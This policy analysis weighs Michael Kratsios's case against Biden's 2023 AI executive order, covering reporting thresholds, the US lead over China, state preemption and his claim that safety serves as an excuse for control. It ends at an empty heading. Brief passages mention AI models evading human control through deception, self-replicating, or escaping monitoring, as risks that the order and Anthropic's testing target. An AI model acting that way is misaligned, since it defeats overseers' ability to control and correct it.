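# Michael Kratsios on Rescinding Biden's AI Executive Order and the Shift Away from Safety

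## What did the two executive orders do, and what was Kratsios's part?

Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US President on science and technology. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on artificial intelligence that his predecessor, Joe Biden, had signed in October 2023. Three days later Trump signed a much shorter order with a different aim. Kratsios worked on the new order before Trump took office, helped write the national plan that resulted from it, and has publicly argued that the Biden order was a mistake. His argument depends largely on what the two orders contain, and accounts of both are often inaccurate.

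Kratsios was deputy US chief technology officer from 2017 to 2019 and chief technology officer until 2021, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Michael Kratsios* (2025). Near the end of that period he was also acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering. In the committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), Democratic senators credited him with "a key role" in the first American executive order on AI, which Trump signed in February 2019. From 2021 to 2025 he was managing director of Scale AI, a company that labels the data developers use to train their models. Trump nominated him to lead OSTP on 22 January 2025. The Senate confirmed him on 25 March by 74 votes to 25, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery's floor log (2025).

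An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. It can set priorities, assign tasks and deadlines, and tell departments how to use powers and money that Congress has already given them. It cannot create a statute or release money Congress has not appropriated, and it can put duties on a private company only where an existing statute allows that. The next President can cancel it with a signature. Biden's order also did not direct independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, because he could only "encourage" them to act.

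### The Biden order

The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long. Most of it assigns tasks to government departments, each with a deadline. Section 4.2 is the part that applied directly to AI developers. There Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President make certain demands of industry for national defence. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples are helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human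 control through deception.

Nobody can tell before training a model whether it will have such abilities, so in practice Biden used compute thresholds to decide who had to report. A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a rule applies to a model, and an operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The main threshold was 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. For models that learn mainly from biological sequence data, it was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed would reach 10^26 in about twelve days. These figures applied until Commerce set its own technical conditions, which Biden told it to keep up to date.

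A developer above the threshold had to tell Commerce, on a continuing basis, about:

- training under way or planned, and how the company was protecting it;
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and what guarded them against theft;
- how the model did in red-team tests, where testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and what the company had done about the results.

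The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over results only if they had tested for one of a few named dangers, including biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and self-replication.

The Biden order required companies to report to the government but not to get its approval before releasing a model. Section 4.2 gave no official the power to license a model or to delay or block its release, and a company that had filed its test results could publish the model the next day.

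Biden did leave room for binding rules elsewhere. He told officials to take steps towards making safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure such as power grids, and he asked the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on "regulating or overseeing" models that might help people build weapons of mass destruction. He also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. None of this amounted to a licensing regime for AI, though someone who feared one could cite parts of the order.

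NIST had 270 days to extend its existing AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI, write the red-teaming guidelines and start on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. The Energy Department had to build tools for model evaluation (structured testing of what a model can do) that covered nuclear, chemical and biological threats. OSTP had to set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, so that suppliers would notice if a customer asked for something dangerous. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grantees to buy from suppliers who followed it. The Defense and Homeland Security departments were to try out AI for finding and fixing security vulnerabilities in government software.

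The other tasks in Biden's order went well beyond security. He asked the Justice Department to coordinate the enforcement of civil-rights law where automated systems discriminate, and the Labor Department to write best practices for employers on job losses, monitoring and pay. He also promoted AI development by directing officials to speed up visas for AI specialists, pilot a shared computing resource for researchers and add at least four national AI research institutes to the existing 25.

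### From revocation to replacement

Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), a general order that cancelled 78 documents. The AI order is item (ggg) on the list. In the opening section, Trump criticises diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but doesn't mention AI, so the order gave no AI-specific reason for the repeal.

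Trump gave his reasons on Thursday 23 January, when he signed the January 2025 order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order takes up barely more than a page in the Federal Register (2025) and puts no duty on any company. Its policy goal is "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump also wrote that AI systems should be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

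The order gave the government three jobs. The Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and the national security adviser had 180 days to submit an action plan for reaching the policy goal. The same three officials had to immediately review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify whatever stood in the way of the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those measures, or propose to, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". That qualification matters because revoking an order does not by itself undo rules and guidance that agencies have already issued under it. The White House budget office (OMB) had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

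In a fact sheet released the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), the White House charged that the Biden order "imposes onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". The fact sheet does not name Kratsios, though he has since made a similar case.

The fact sheet is also one source of the confusion about dates, because it attributes the revocation of Biden's order to "today's executive order". Trump's order that day already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", since Biden's order had been rescinded three days earlier. The mistake persists in the policy database of the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An entry there dates the 23 January order to 20 January and says it revoked both Biden's order and all actions taken under it. It revoked neither. Trump confirmed in a letter to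 the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025 that the general rescission order of 20 January had revoked Biden's. The White House sent a copy of that order with the letter. The notes to the US Code that CounselStack reproduces also attribute the revocation to that order.

### Kratsios's part

Kratsios was involved before Trump took office. In December 2024, Axios' *Trump names picks for key science and AI posts* (2024) reported that he had been helping to lead technology policy for the transition, the team that prepares a new President's first months. He confirmed that he had worked on the order in a talk on 30 July 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). "When we were working on this executive order during transition", he recalled,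 there was a debate about whether another AI strategy was the right way to move on from Biden's. They decided they wanted actions instead, which is why they ordered an "action plan" and gave themselves six months to produce it. He said "we" throughout and did not claim any particular clause, so it is fair to call him one of the order's authors, but not its sole author.

The order gave Kratsios's duties to the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, a post Trump had chosen him for that didn't need a Senate vote. His other post, director of OSTP, did need one, and the Senate didn't confirm him until two months after Trump signed the order. The order put him in charge of the plan and the review together with the investor David Sacks, who held the AI and crypto post, and the national security adviser. It also required the budget office to coordinate with him in rewriting its two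 memoranda.

OSTP then asked the public what the plan should contain and, by Kratsios's count, received 10,000 responses, from AI companies, banks, civil-society groups and some Hollywood stars. According to the law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. That was one day after the 180-day deadline.

### What ended and what survived

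The rescission on 20 January immediately ended the order's requirement that developers above the compute threshold report their training runs and test results to Commerce. The requirement had been in force until that day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*, and outsiders knew little about how it had worked because the exchanges between companies and government were confidential.

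Much of the rest was already finished. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told the newspaper that "the executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded." Agencies had written their reports, which anyone could still use. She added that the order had built on themes from Trump's first term, which would include Kratsios's own work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* largely agreed that the tasks were finished and concluded that the repeal itself "had little substantive impact".

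Givens's point holds for the one-off tasks, since most of the order's deadlines were 270 days or less and had passed by the summer of 2024. It holds less well for recurring duties. Besides the developers' reports, Biden had asked for yearly assessments of how AI might endanger critical infrastructure and a yearly report on stress tests of DNA screening, and those instructions ended when the order was rescinded. The Conference Board, a business research group, was a little more careful than Givens, noting that much of the agencies' work was complete but some was still in progress.

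Several things outlived the order, at least for a while. The two OMB memoranda stayed in force until the budget office revised them. So did a national security memorandum of October 2024, which the order had called for and which told defence and intelligence agencies how to adopt AI. The new administration had to review it but had not cancelled it. The US AI Safety Institute, the federal testing centre in the Commerce Department, also stayed open and continued under new names. As The Conference Board pointed out, it had a legal foundation separate from the order. The summary of *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, a short note that the legal scholar Kevin Frazier published on 21 January (Frazier, 2025), therefore overstated the effect of the repeal when it described it as reversing the creation of infrastructure for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of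 the day.

Alondra Nelson, who had run OSTP for a time under Biden, called the rescission a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement". She said this before Trump signed the replacement order on 23 January. That order only partly addresses her criticism, because it sets a goal but leaves the policy to a plan that was still six months away.

Trump also at first left in place a separate, week-old Biden order on building data centres for AI. When asked about it, he did not seem to know of it, but told reporters it sounded like "something that I would like" and that he would not rescind it. He revoked it on 23 July 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out.

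## Did the Biden order hold back American AI, as Kratsios says?

Kratsios gave his fullest public account of the repeal in the talk at CSIS on 30 July 2025, a week after the AI Action Plan came out. When his interviewer, the AI researcher Gregory Allen, asked what people should notice in the plan, Kratsios first said that Washington had spent four years under Biden arguing intensely about "hypothetical risks" and whether Americans should be scared of AI. He said that "fear was what led almost all of their policy decisions", and that Biden's officials wrote that fear into the 2023 order.

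Kratsios said Biden's order had put "very weird, arbitrary limits around pre-deployment testing", and that people in the industry had come to fear the government would "come down and overly regulate this technology". Later in the talk, he said Biden's officials were "manically obsessed with existential risk", meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's future. He said they believed the government's only purpose was to reduce that risk, and that the result was a "complete assault of the AI industry".

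Kratsios makes two more arguments about the effects of policy. He told a House subcommittee on 14 January 2026 that the United States had a comfortable lead in AI in 2020 and that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024 (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). He also argued, both there and at CSIS, that having many differing rules helps the biggest companies, because start-ups can't afford the lawyers.

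### Fear and existential risk

The tasks Biden assigned give some indication of his administration's motives, though motives are hard to test. An administration that cared only about extinction would probably not have asked the Labor Department for advice on workplace monitoring or tried to speed up visas for AI specialists. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, an Associated Press report, described much of the order as setting off a "sprint" by agencies to study how AI affects everything from cybersecurity to schools, workplaces and public benefits. The reporting rule comes closest to existential risk when it mentions models that evade human control through deception, which Biden listed alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks.

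Kratsios's own remarks don't fit together well either. His line about a manic obsession implies that officials shared a single concern, but shortly afterward he complained that nobody in those years could define AI safety. He said it meant diversity issues to some people and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to others.

A milder version of his claim is easier to defend. He told CSIS that the government has a responsibility to evaluate weapons risks from AI and called this work "critically important", but he objected to making it the "dominant driving force" of AI policy. He pointed out that existential risk gets one place in the Action Plan, a 30-page document "that covers 90 other things". So part of the dispute is about how much weight to give danger relative to growth, and people who read both orders correctly can still disagree about that.

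### What the order limited

Biden's order required developers above the compute threshold to report to the Commerce Department, but they could release a model whatever its tests showed. The order didn't cap what companies could build or make them pass a test before release, although the phrase "limits around pre-deployment testing" sounds as though it did.

Kratsios evidently knew how the rule worked, because later in the same conversation he accurately described it as a threshold above which a model's risks "needed to be disclosed to the Commerce Department". He also called the threshold a "compute limit", so by "limits" he may have meant the point at which the reporting requirement began. If so, his wording was loose but not false. Still, anyone who heard only his opening remarks would probably think the Biden order restricted models directly.

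### Was the threshold arbitrary?

Kratsios has a stronger case that the order's main threshold, 10^26 training operations, was arbitrary. He said the number was "pulled out of thin air by some think tank". He also said that more than 33 models had passed it by July 2025, and cited this as an example of Biden's officials failing to think about how things would change.

Whether a model crosses the threshold depends mainly on its size and on how much text its developer trains it on. The usual approximation is:

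training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and a token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six.

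Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, while the Biden order was in force. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is just under 40% of the threshold. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. So one of the largest models anyone could download at the time fell below the main reporting threshold.

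Newer evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic. Responding to an OpenAI proposal that AI companies agree on limits tied to how well their models predict text, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers get more ability out of the same amount of computing, and concluded that training compute is no longer a good enough guide to what a model can do.

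This supports Kratsios on one point. Biden's officials wanted to hear about models with dangerous abilities and used compute as a stand-in for those abilities. If record-setting models can fall below the threshold, compute is a poor stand-in, and it would have become worse each year if nobody had changed the number. Biden did tell Commerce to keep the technical conditions up to date, so the 2023 figure was not necessarily permanent. But Commerce would have had to keep revising it as the technology changed, and it's not obvious what number would have worked.

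The same evidence undermines his other complaint, that the order was an assault on the industry. A company did not have to report a model below the main threshold unless another part of the rule covered it, such as the lower threshold for biological models. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below the main threshold, a leading developer would have had little to report on them. Kratsios and Kaplan both think the threshold was a bad one, Kratsios because so many models had passed it and Kaplan because so many good models hadn't.

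Kratsios gave no source for his figure of 33 models, which is also hard to reconcile with Kaplan's disclosure. Both can be true, since other companies may have used far more computing than Anthropic did. Kratsios's figure may also mistakenly rely on a threshold ten times lower than the order's. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models at 10^25 operations, and many more models, including Llama 3.1 405B, had passed that threshold by mid-2025.

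Measuring how well a model predicts text has the same problem as measuring compute. Radar Digital reported Kaplan's figures for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the developer rewards a model for good results on tasks. Anthropic responds by testing what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI they do themselves, with outside evaluators observing. Kaplan took the weakness of these measures as a reason to inspect models more closely, whereas Kratsios used the threshold's weakness to argue against the Biden order as a whole.

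### Did the order slow anyone down?

The word "stifle" comes more from the White House than from Kratsios. When Trump signed the replacement order, the administration said that Biden's had created burdensome requirements that "would stifle private sector innovation". This was a prediction, although Biden's order had by then been in force for almost 15 months. The new order told officials to look for existing policies that were getting in the way of AI, but O'Brien and Parvini noticed that it didn't name any.

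Kratsios was one of those officials, and six months later at CSIS he still gave no example of a model delayed or an investment cancelled because of the order, and no estimate of what the reporting had cost. American companies released GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, among others, during 2024, so the order clearly didn't halt development. Kratsios could still be right, because they might have released more, or sooner, without it. A proper test would need the companies' own compliance costs, or a comparison between developers just above the threshold and similar ones just below it. That comparison would be difficult because so few companies are near the threshold and their reports are confidential.

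The reporting rule's direct cost was probably small for the companies it covered. A developer that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can also pay a few people to report it to the Commerce Department. Another Biden policy may have affected smaller firms. In 2024 the administration told federal agencies to show that their AI tools weren't harming the public, or stop using them. The requirement applied to the agencies, but a small company selling software to one of them may well have had to supply some of the proof. Kratsios didn't raise this at CSIS, though it would have been a better example of a burden than the reporting rule.

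His better argument is that the order made companies fear heavy regulation was coming, and that fear had some basis. Biden had left open the possibility of binding rules on weapons-related models and critical infrastructure. Commerce could also change the technical conditions for reporting without asking Congress, so it could have raised an outdated threshold or lowered it until many more firms had to report. An investor deciding in 2024 whether to fund a new AI company had reason to consider this, even if the company was far below the 10^26 threshold.

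Supporters of the repeal also had a legal objection. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, which called the order a "classic case of government overreach" and welcomed its end as preserving "the proper limits of presidential emergency powers". The order's reporting duty was based on the Defense Production Act. Even if the duty is light, someone can reasonably object to a President using that act on software companies in peacetime, because the next President may use it to impose heavier requirements. Bob Gourley, a former technology chief of the Defense Intelligence Agency, made the more common argument, writing that AI has many problems, that most of them need faster innovation, and that getting rid of the order was therefore "a great move".

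Alondra Nelson, the former acting head of OSTP, disputed that Biden had traded innovation for safety, telling O'Brien and Parvini that his policies aimed to protect both. She called the replacement order "backward looking" because it sent agencies to review programmes "that are already helping people", with the implied aim of undoing them. She also worried about who would benefit, and said the coming weeks would show whether there would be a level playing field for every developer or "just the tech billionaires".

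The repeal also caused uncertainty. Eric Gastfriend, who headed the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that agencies froze their work on Biden's AI policies as soon as Trump revoked the order. He called Trump's January 2025 order a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy, which took another six months. If fear of unknown rules discourages investment, those months of waiting should count too, though companies may have minded less because they expected the new rules to be lighter. Kratsios's point about expectations remains plausible, but the chilling effect is very hard to measure and too uncertain to be called an assault.

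### The gap with China

In his House testimony, Kratsios compared the United States with its "closest competitors", presumably meaning China above all. Right after his claim about the shrinking lead, he credited Trump with restoring "a spirit of confidence" among American innovators. He didn't say outright in that opening statement that the Biden order had shrunk the lead, but a listener could easily have concluded that it had.

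There is good evidence that China was catching up. The Washington Times reported that on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model it described as "on par" with OpenAI's technology. DeepSeek must have done the work before the repeal, so the release fits Kratsios's claim that the gap had narrowed by 2024.

The dates fit the Biden order less well. Kratsios described the period from 2020 to 2024, but Biden didn't sign the order until October 2023. He gave Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duty, so developers were under it for about a year at most. But OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Kratsios presented at CSIS as a product of American research, suggests that the American lead was still large then. If most of the narrowing happened in 2023 and 2024, it overlapped with the order more than the full period implies.

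Even so, an overlap in time doesn't establish the cause. A gap can close because the leader slows down or because the follower speeds up, and only the first would count against Biden's order. DeepSeek's model shows China speeding up. One likely reason is the algorithmic progress that Kaplan described, because a country with fewer advanced chips benefits greatly when good models need less computing. Chinese engineers can also study and build on some of the methods American developers use, which are published, and on the whole models that Meta publishes.

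Access to chips also matters, and Kratsios agrees. He told CSIS that restrictions on selling chipmaking machinery to China were among the first Trump administration's strongest and most effective actions, and he wanted better enforcement of the rules on chips. Allen cited a Financial Times report that more than a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips reached China in 2025 despite the controls. China's access to chips did not depend on whether American developers reported their test results to the Commerce Department.

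At CSIS, Kratsios also said the United States was in a position of "extreme strength", with the best chips, models and applications in the world. He was speaking six months after the repeal, which was probably too soon for it to have reversed a serious decline. More likely, the United States was still ahead in January 2025, but by a smaller margin than before.

### Large firms, start-ups and the states

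Kratsios is right that complying with regulation burdens small companies much more than large ones, because reading a law, hiring lawyers and filing reports costs roughly the same whether a company has ten employees or a hundred thousand. He said at CSIS that a start-up facing one AI law in California and another in Colorado has a hard time complying with both, while a technology giant "probably" has enough lawyers to figure it out. He told the House subcommittee that a "patchwork" of state laws suits "deep-pocketed" companies best.

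The Biden reporting rule largely avoided this problem because its main threshold was so high. Few companies could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and those that could were not struggling start-ups. David Sacks, who worked on the Action Plan with Kratsios, later came close to accepting this kind of design. In October 2026 he attacked a draft safety bill in Congress, which he said Anthropic had written, because it treated any model above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Biden threshold, as a frontier model. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". But he also wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies".

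The start-up argument applies better to state laws, and Kratsios has increasingly used it against them. His remedy is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. He said at CSIS that any AI rules should be the same across the country. Congress had just dropped a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a large budget bill, and he admitted that the White House could do little alone, calling two of the available options "pretty niche". In December 2025 Trump tried to do more by executive order and told Kratsios and Sacks to draft legislation for Congress. Kratsios told the subcommittee that their proposal would not preempt lawful state rules on child safety, on computing and data infrastructure, or on how states buy and use AI themselves. When a Republican member asked whether the lack of preemption was the main hurdle to innovation, he said it was "certainly up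 there".

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the full House science committee, told Kratsios at the same hearing that she thought Trump's December order was unconstitutional. Lima-Strong reported that she objected to its directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold billions of dollars in broadband funding. She didn't defend every state law, and noted that California's governor had vetoed a bill that went too far. But she complained that Washington wanted to stop the states from acting while Congress passed nothing itself. She also cited a letter against hasty preemption from 36 state attorneys general of both parties. The Republican chairman, Jay Obernolte, took the middle position that Congress should first define what only the federal government may regulate, and the states could then experiment with the rest.

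The patchwork has grown since then. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute. Although the think tank generally favours free markets, Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Biden's reporting duty was a narrower form of mandatory transparency that applied uniformly across the country. Keeping it would not have prevented the state laws, since the order didn't override them, but repealing it left the states as the main source of binding duties for frontier developers.

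California may soon regulate more than the largest AI developers. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Nelson was one of the experts who advised on them. These are proposals, and legislators could still exempt small companies. If they don't, a start-up in California would have to meet standards and pay for testing that the Biden order did not require of it, and Kratsios's argument about lawyers and deep pockets would be much stronger than it was in 2023.

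## What does Kratsios mean when he says safety becomes an excuse for control?

Kratsios also objects to AI safety policy because it gives governments power, regardless of what the rules cost companies. He made this objection most sharply in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of international AI meetings that began in Britain in 2023. In his speech, which the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he complained that "too many international forums" keep up an "atmosphere of fear", and gave as an example the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of member states. He said that "ideological, risk-focused obsessions", such as climate and equity, become "excuses for bureaucratic management and centralization". In his view, they make it more likely that someone will use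 AI for "tyrannical control" "in the name of safety".

The excuses Kratsios named are climate and equity, which he thinks officials pursue in the name of safety. That isn't quite the same as saying that safety is a pretext for control. "Pretext" would also suggest that the officials never believed in the danger, whereas a worry that becomes an excuse may have started out sincere. He didn't mention tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks in this passage. But his complaint is wider than his two examples, because he went on to criticise any AI policy focused on "safety and speculative risks", which he said entrenches incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

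The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) records an earlier version of this argument, which he gave to the Security Council on 24 September 2025. He said that "broad over regulation" encourages centralisation and "increases the danger that these tools will be used for tyranny and conquest". He separately criticised "ideological fixations" on social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk". In New Delhi he linked the two points, arguing that the fixations themselves led to centralisation, and left existential risk off the list. The omission probably means little, since he attacked "speculative risks" moments later.

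CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* links the administration's rejection of global rules to its doubts about large-scale AI risks. That fits Kratsios's 2025 remarks. But his argument about power doesn't depend on those doubts, because a person can take the risks seriously and still fear a world regulator.

### The argument in steps

Kratsios has never set the whole argument out in order. Pieced together from his speeches and interviews, it seems to go like this:

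1. "AI safety" has no agreed meaning.
2. Officials can therefore use it to justify almost any political goal.
3. Pursuing so broad a goal takes a central authority with power over AI.
4. Whoever holds that authority can abuse it, and AI would make the abuse more effective.

### Did anyone define safety?

Senator Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, raised a similar point months before Kratsios complained at CSIS that nobody could define safety. In written questions after Kratsios's nomination hearing (Senate Commerce Committee, *Republican Questions for the Record*, 2025), Sullivan objected that Vice President Kamala Harris had tried to redefine an existential threat to include bias, discrimination and disinformation. He wrote that some of these harms "delve into social policy realms". Kratsios replied that he would work on a risk-based approach for each sector and use of AI, but he didn't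 address the criticism of Harris.

Sullivan was referring to a speech Harris gave at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his order. *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) partly supports him. Harris used "existential threats" in the usual sense for AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons. She then said that other harms "also feel existential" to many people, and gave the example of an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, asking, "Is that not existential for him?" Sullivan applied the phrase "full spectrum" to existential threats, but Harris used it in her definition of AI safety, which covered threats to humanity as a whole as well as to individuals, communities and institutions.

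Biden's officials deliberately defined safety. In a note to reporters, Harris's office listed "Defining AI Safety" among the main goals of her speech (The American Presidency Project, 2023). Kratsios is wrong that nobody could say what the word meant, but he has a good case that it covered too much. Checking a welfare algorithm for bias and checking whether a model can help design a pathogen require different experts and laws. Using one word for both also made it easy for anyone who disliked the bias checks to dismiss the pathogen checks.

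Narrower definitions of safety were available. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who spoke at the same Security Council debate as Kratsios, picked out three risks from the International AI Safety Report: the concentration of power, malicious use, and humans losing control of AI. He chairs the report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. These risks are clearly defined, even though people can dispute how likely they are.

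### Does a vague word discredit a specific test?

A broad aim can come to include political goals. In the Security Council debate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres moved from autonomous weapons to disinformation, the energy and water that large models use, and poorer countries' access to computing. Kratsios may be thinking of that energy use when he lists climate as an AI obsession, though he hasn't explained it.

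The goals Kratsios prefers are about as broad as Harris's. In New Delhi he wanted a national framework that protects children, prevents censorship, respects intellectual property, and safeguards workers, families and communities. The Trump administration also still uses the word "safe". Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) cites budget-office guidance from April 2025 that tells federal agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient" while protecting civil rights and privacy.

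Because "safety" is a vague word, it makes sense to ask officials exactly what they want to measure. Once they have answered, the label matters little. Whether a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus does not depend on anyone's views about diversity. Kratsios accepts this in practice. At CSIS he described how biologists question a model and try to draw out something dangerous, and he wanted the government to supply experts for such work. He also warned that measuring models is "still an open scientific question". That is a fair criticism of today's tests and a reason to improve them, but it has nothing to do with hidden political aims.

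### How much control do safety rules give?

Biden's reporting rule only gathered information. That can be a first step towards control, since a government can't regulate what it doesn't know about, but a duty to report is far from tyranny. Kratsios favours regulators with much stronger powers. He wants the Food and Drug Administration, which can keep an unsafe device off the market, to oversee AI used in medical diagnosis. He seems to object instead to one body having authority over AI in general, whether in Washington, Brussels or New York.

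His New Delhi example doesn't fit that description well. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel in August 2025 to assess evidence and build agreement between countries. Neither can ban a model or fine a company. Kratsios himself said that joining such efforts is "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". If the Global Dialogue is merely symbolic, it can't also lead to tyranny unless countries later give it more power.

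The atmosphere there is also less fearful than he suggested. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reported that many delegates at its first session praised what AI could do. On the day Kratsios spoke in New Delhi, Guterres called for "less hype, less fear" and "more facts and evidence", according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). Guterres was promoting the scientific panel, whose 40 members the General Assembly had just confirmed. Although he wasn't replying to Kratsios, he addressed the same objection by arguing that good science lets governments replace rough measures with "smarter, risk-based guardrails" (The Korea Times, 2026).

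Still, people have called for the kind of control Kratsios opposes, and someone would have to enforce the rules they want. At the Security Council, Guterres asked for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and a binding treaty by 2026 against weapons that kill without human control. Bengio said governments need "substantial visibility and control" over AI advances, and Panama's foreign minister wanted an international regulatory framework for developing and deploying the technology.

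The UN's membership is a better argument for Kratsios's position than any he has made. China's representative told the same meeting that the UN should have "a central role in global AI governance". A global regulator with real power would answer partly to governments that censor and spy on their own citizens, and it is reasonable to worry about what they would call safety. Russia's representative made the opposite complaint, that Western states have too many seats on the Security Council. The United States and Russia would each struggle to trust a regulator that the other could influence.

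Staying out has risks too. After the Security Council debate, Axios (2025) warned that the United States may not be part of any global agreement on how to deal with AI disasters if they happen. A national agency can't do much about a dangerous model that someone trains abroad. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes that the American rejection marked a change of tone. Harris had said in London that technology with global impact "deserves global action".

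### The nuclear comparison

In New Delhi Kratsios warned against letting AI go the way of nuclear power, "a foundation for a future of abundance, abandoned and left unrealized". He didn't spell out the history, but the usual account is that public fear and heavy regulation stopped countries from building reactors, leaving them with less energy and more pollution. On this view, excessive caution does real harm that is hard to see, because nobody notices the power stations that were never built. The same could be true of medicines that AI might have helped discover.

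American utilities did stop ordering reactors in the late 1970s, partly out of fear, but also because costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly. International control probably wasn't a cause. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites to check that countries don't divert material to weapons. France joined it and went on to get most of its electricity from reactors. The nuclear comparison therefore works better as a warning about domestic politics than as an argument against UN forums.

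Several people have drawn the opposite lesson from nuclear history. Guterres cited arms control as proof that countries can agree on rules for dangerous technologies. Bengio wanted ways to verify AI agreements "just like we did for nuclear", because countries may not trust each other. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an IAEA-type body for AI at the New Delhi summit. They were mostly thinking of nuclear weapons, while Kratsios was thinking of power stations. AI resembles both, so neither side can settle the matter by analogy.

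The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also did much to turn the public against nuclear power. Someone who wants people to embrace AI has good reason to prevent similar accidents with AI. Kratsios came close to making this point when he told the summit that a lack of trust was one of two main things limiting American use of AI. He said that policy frameworks, including regulatory ones, are "necessary to earn the public's trust in AI".

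### Who would abuse AI?

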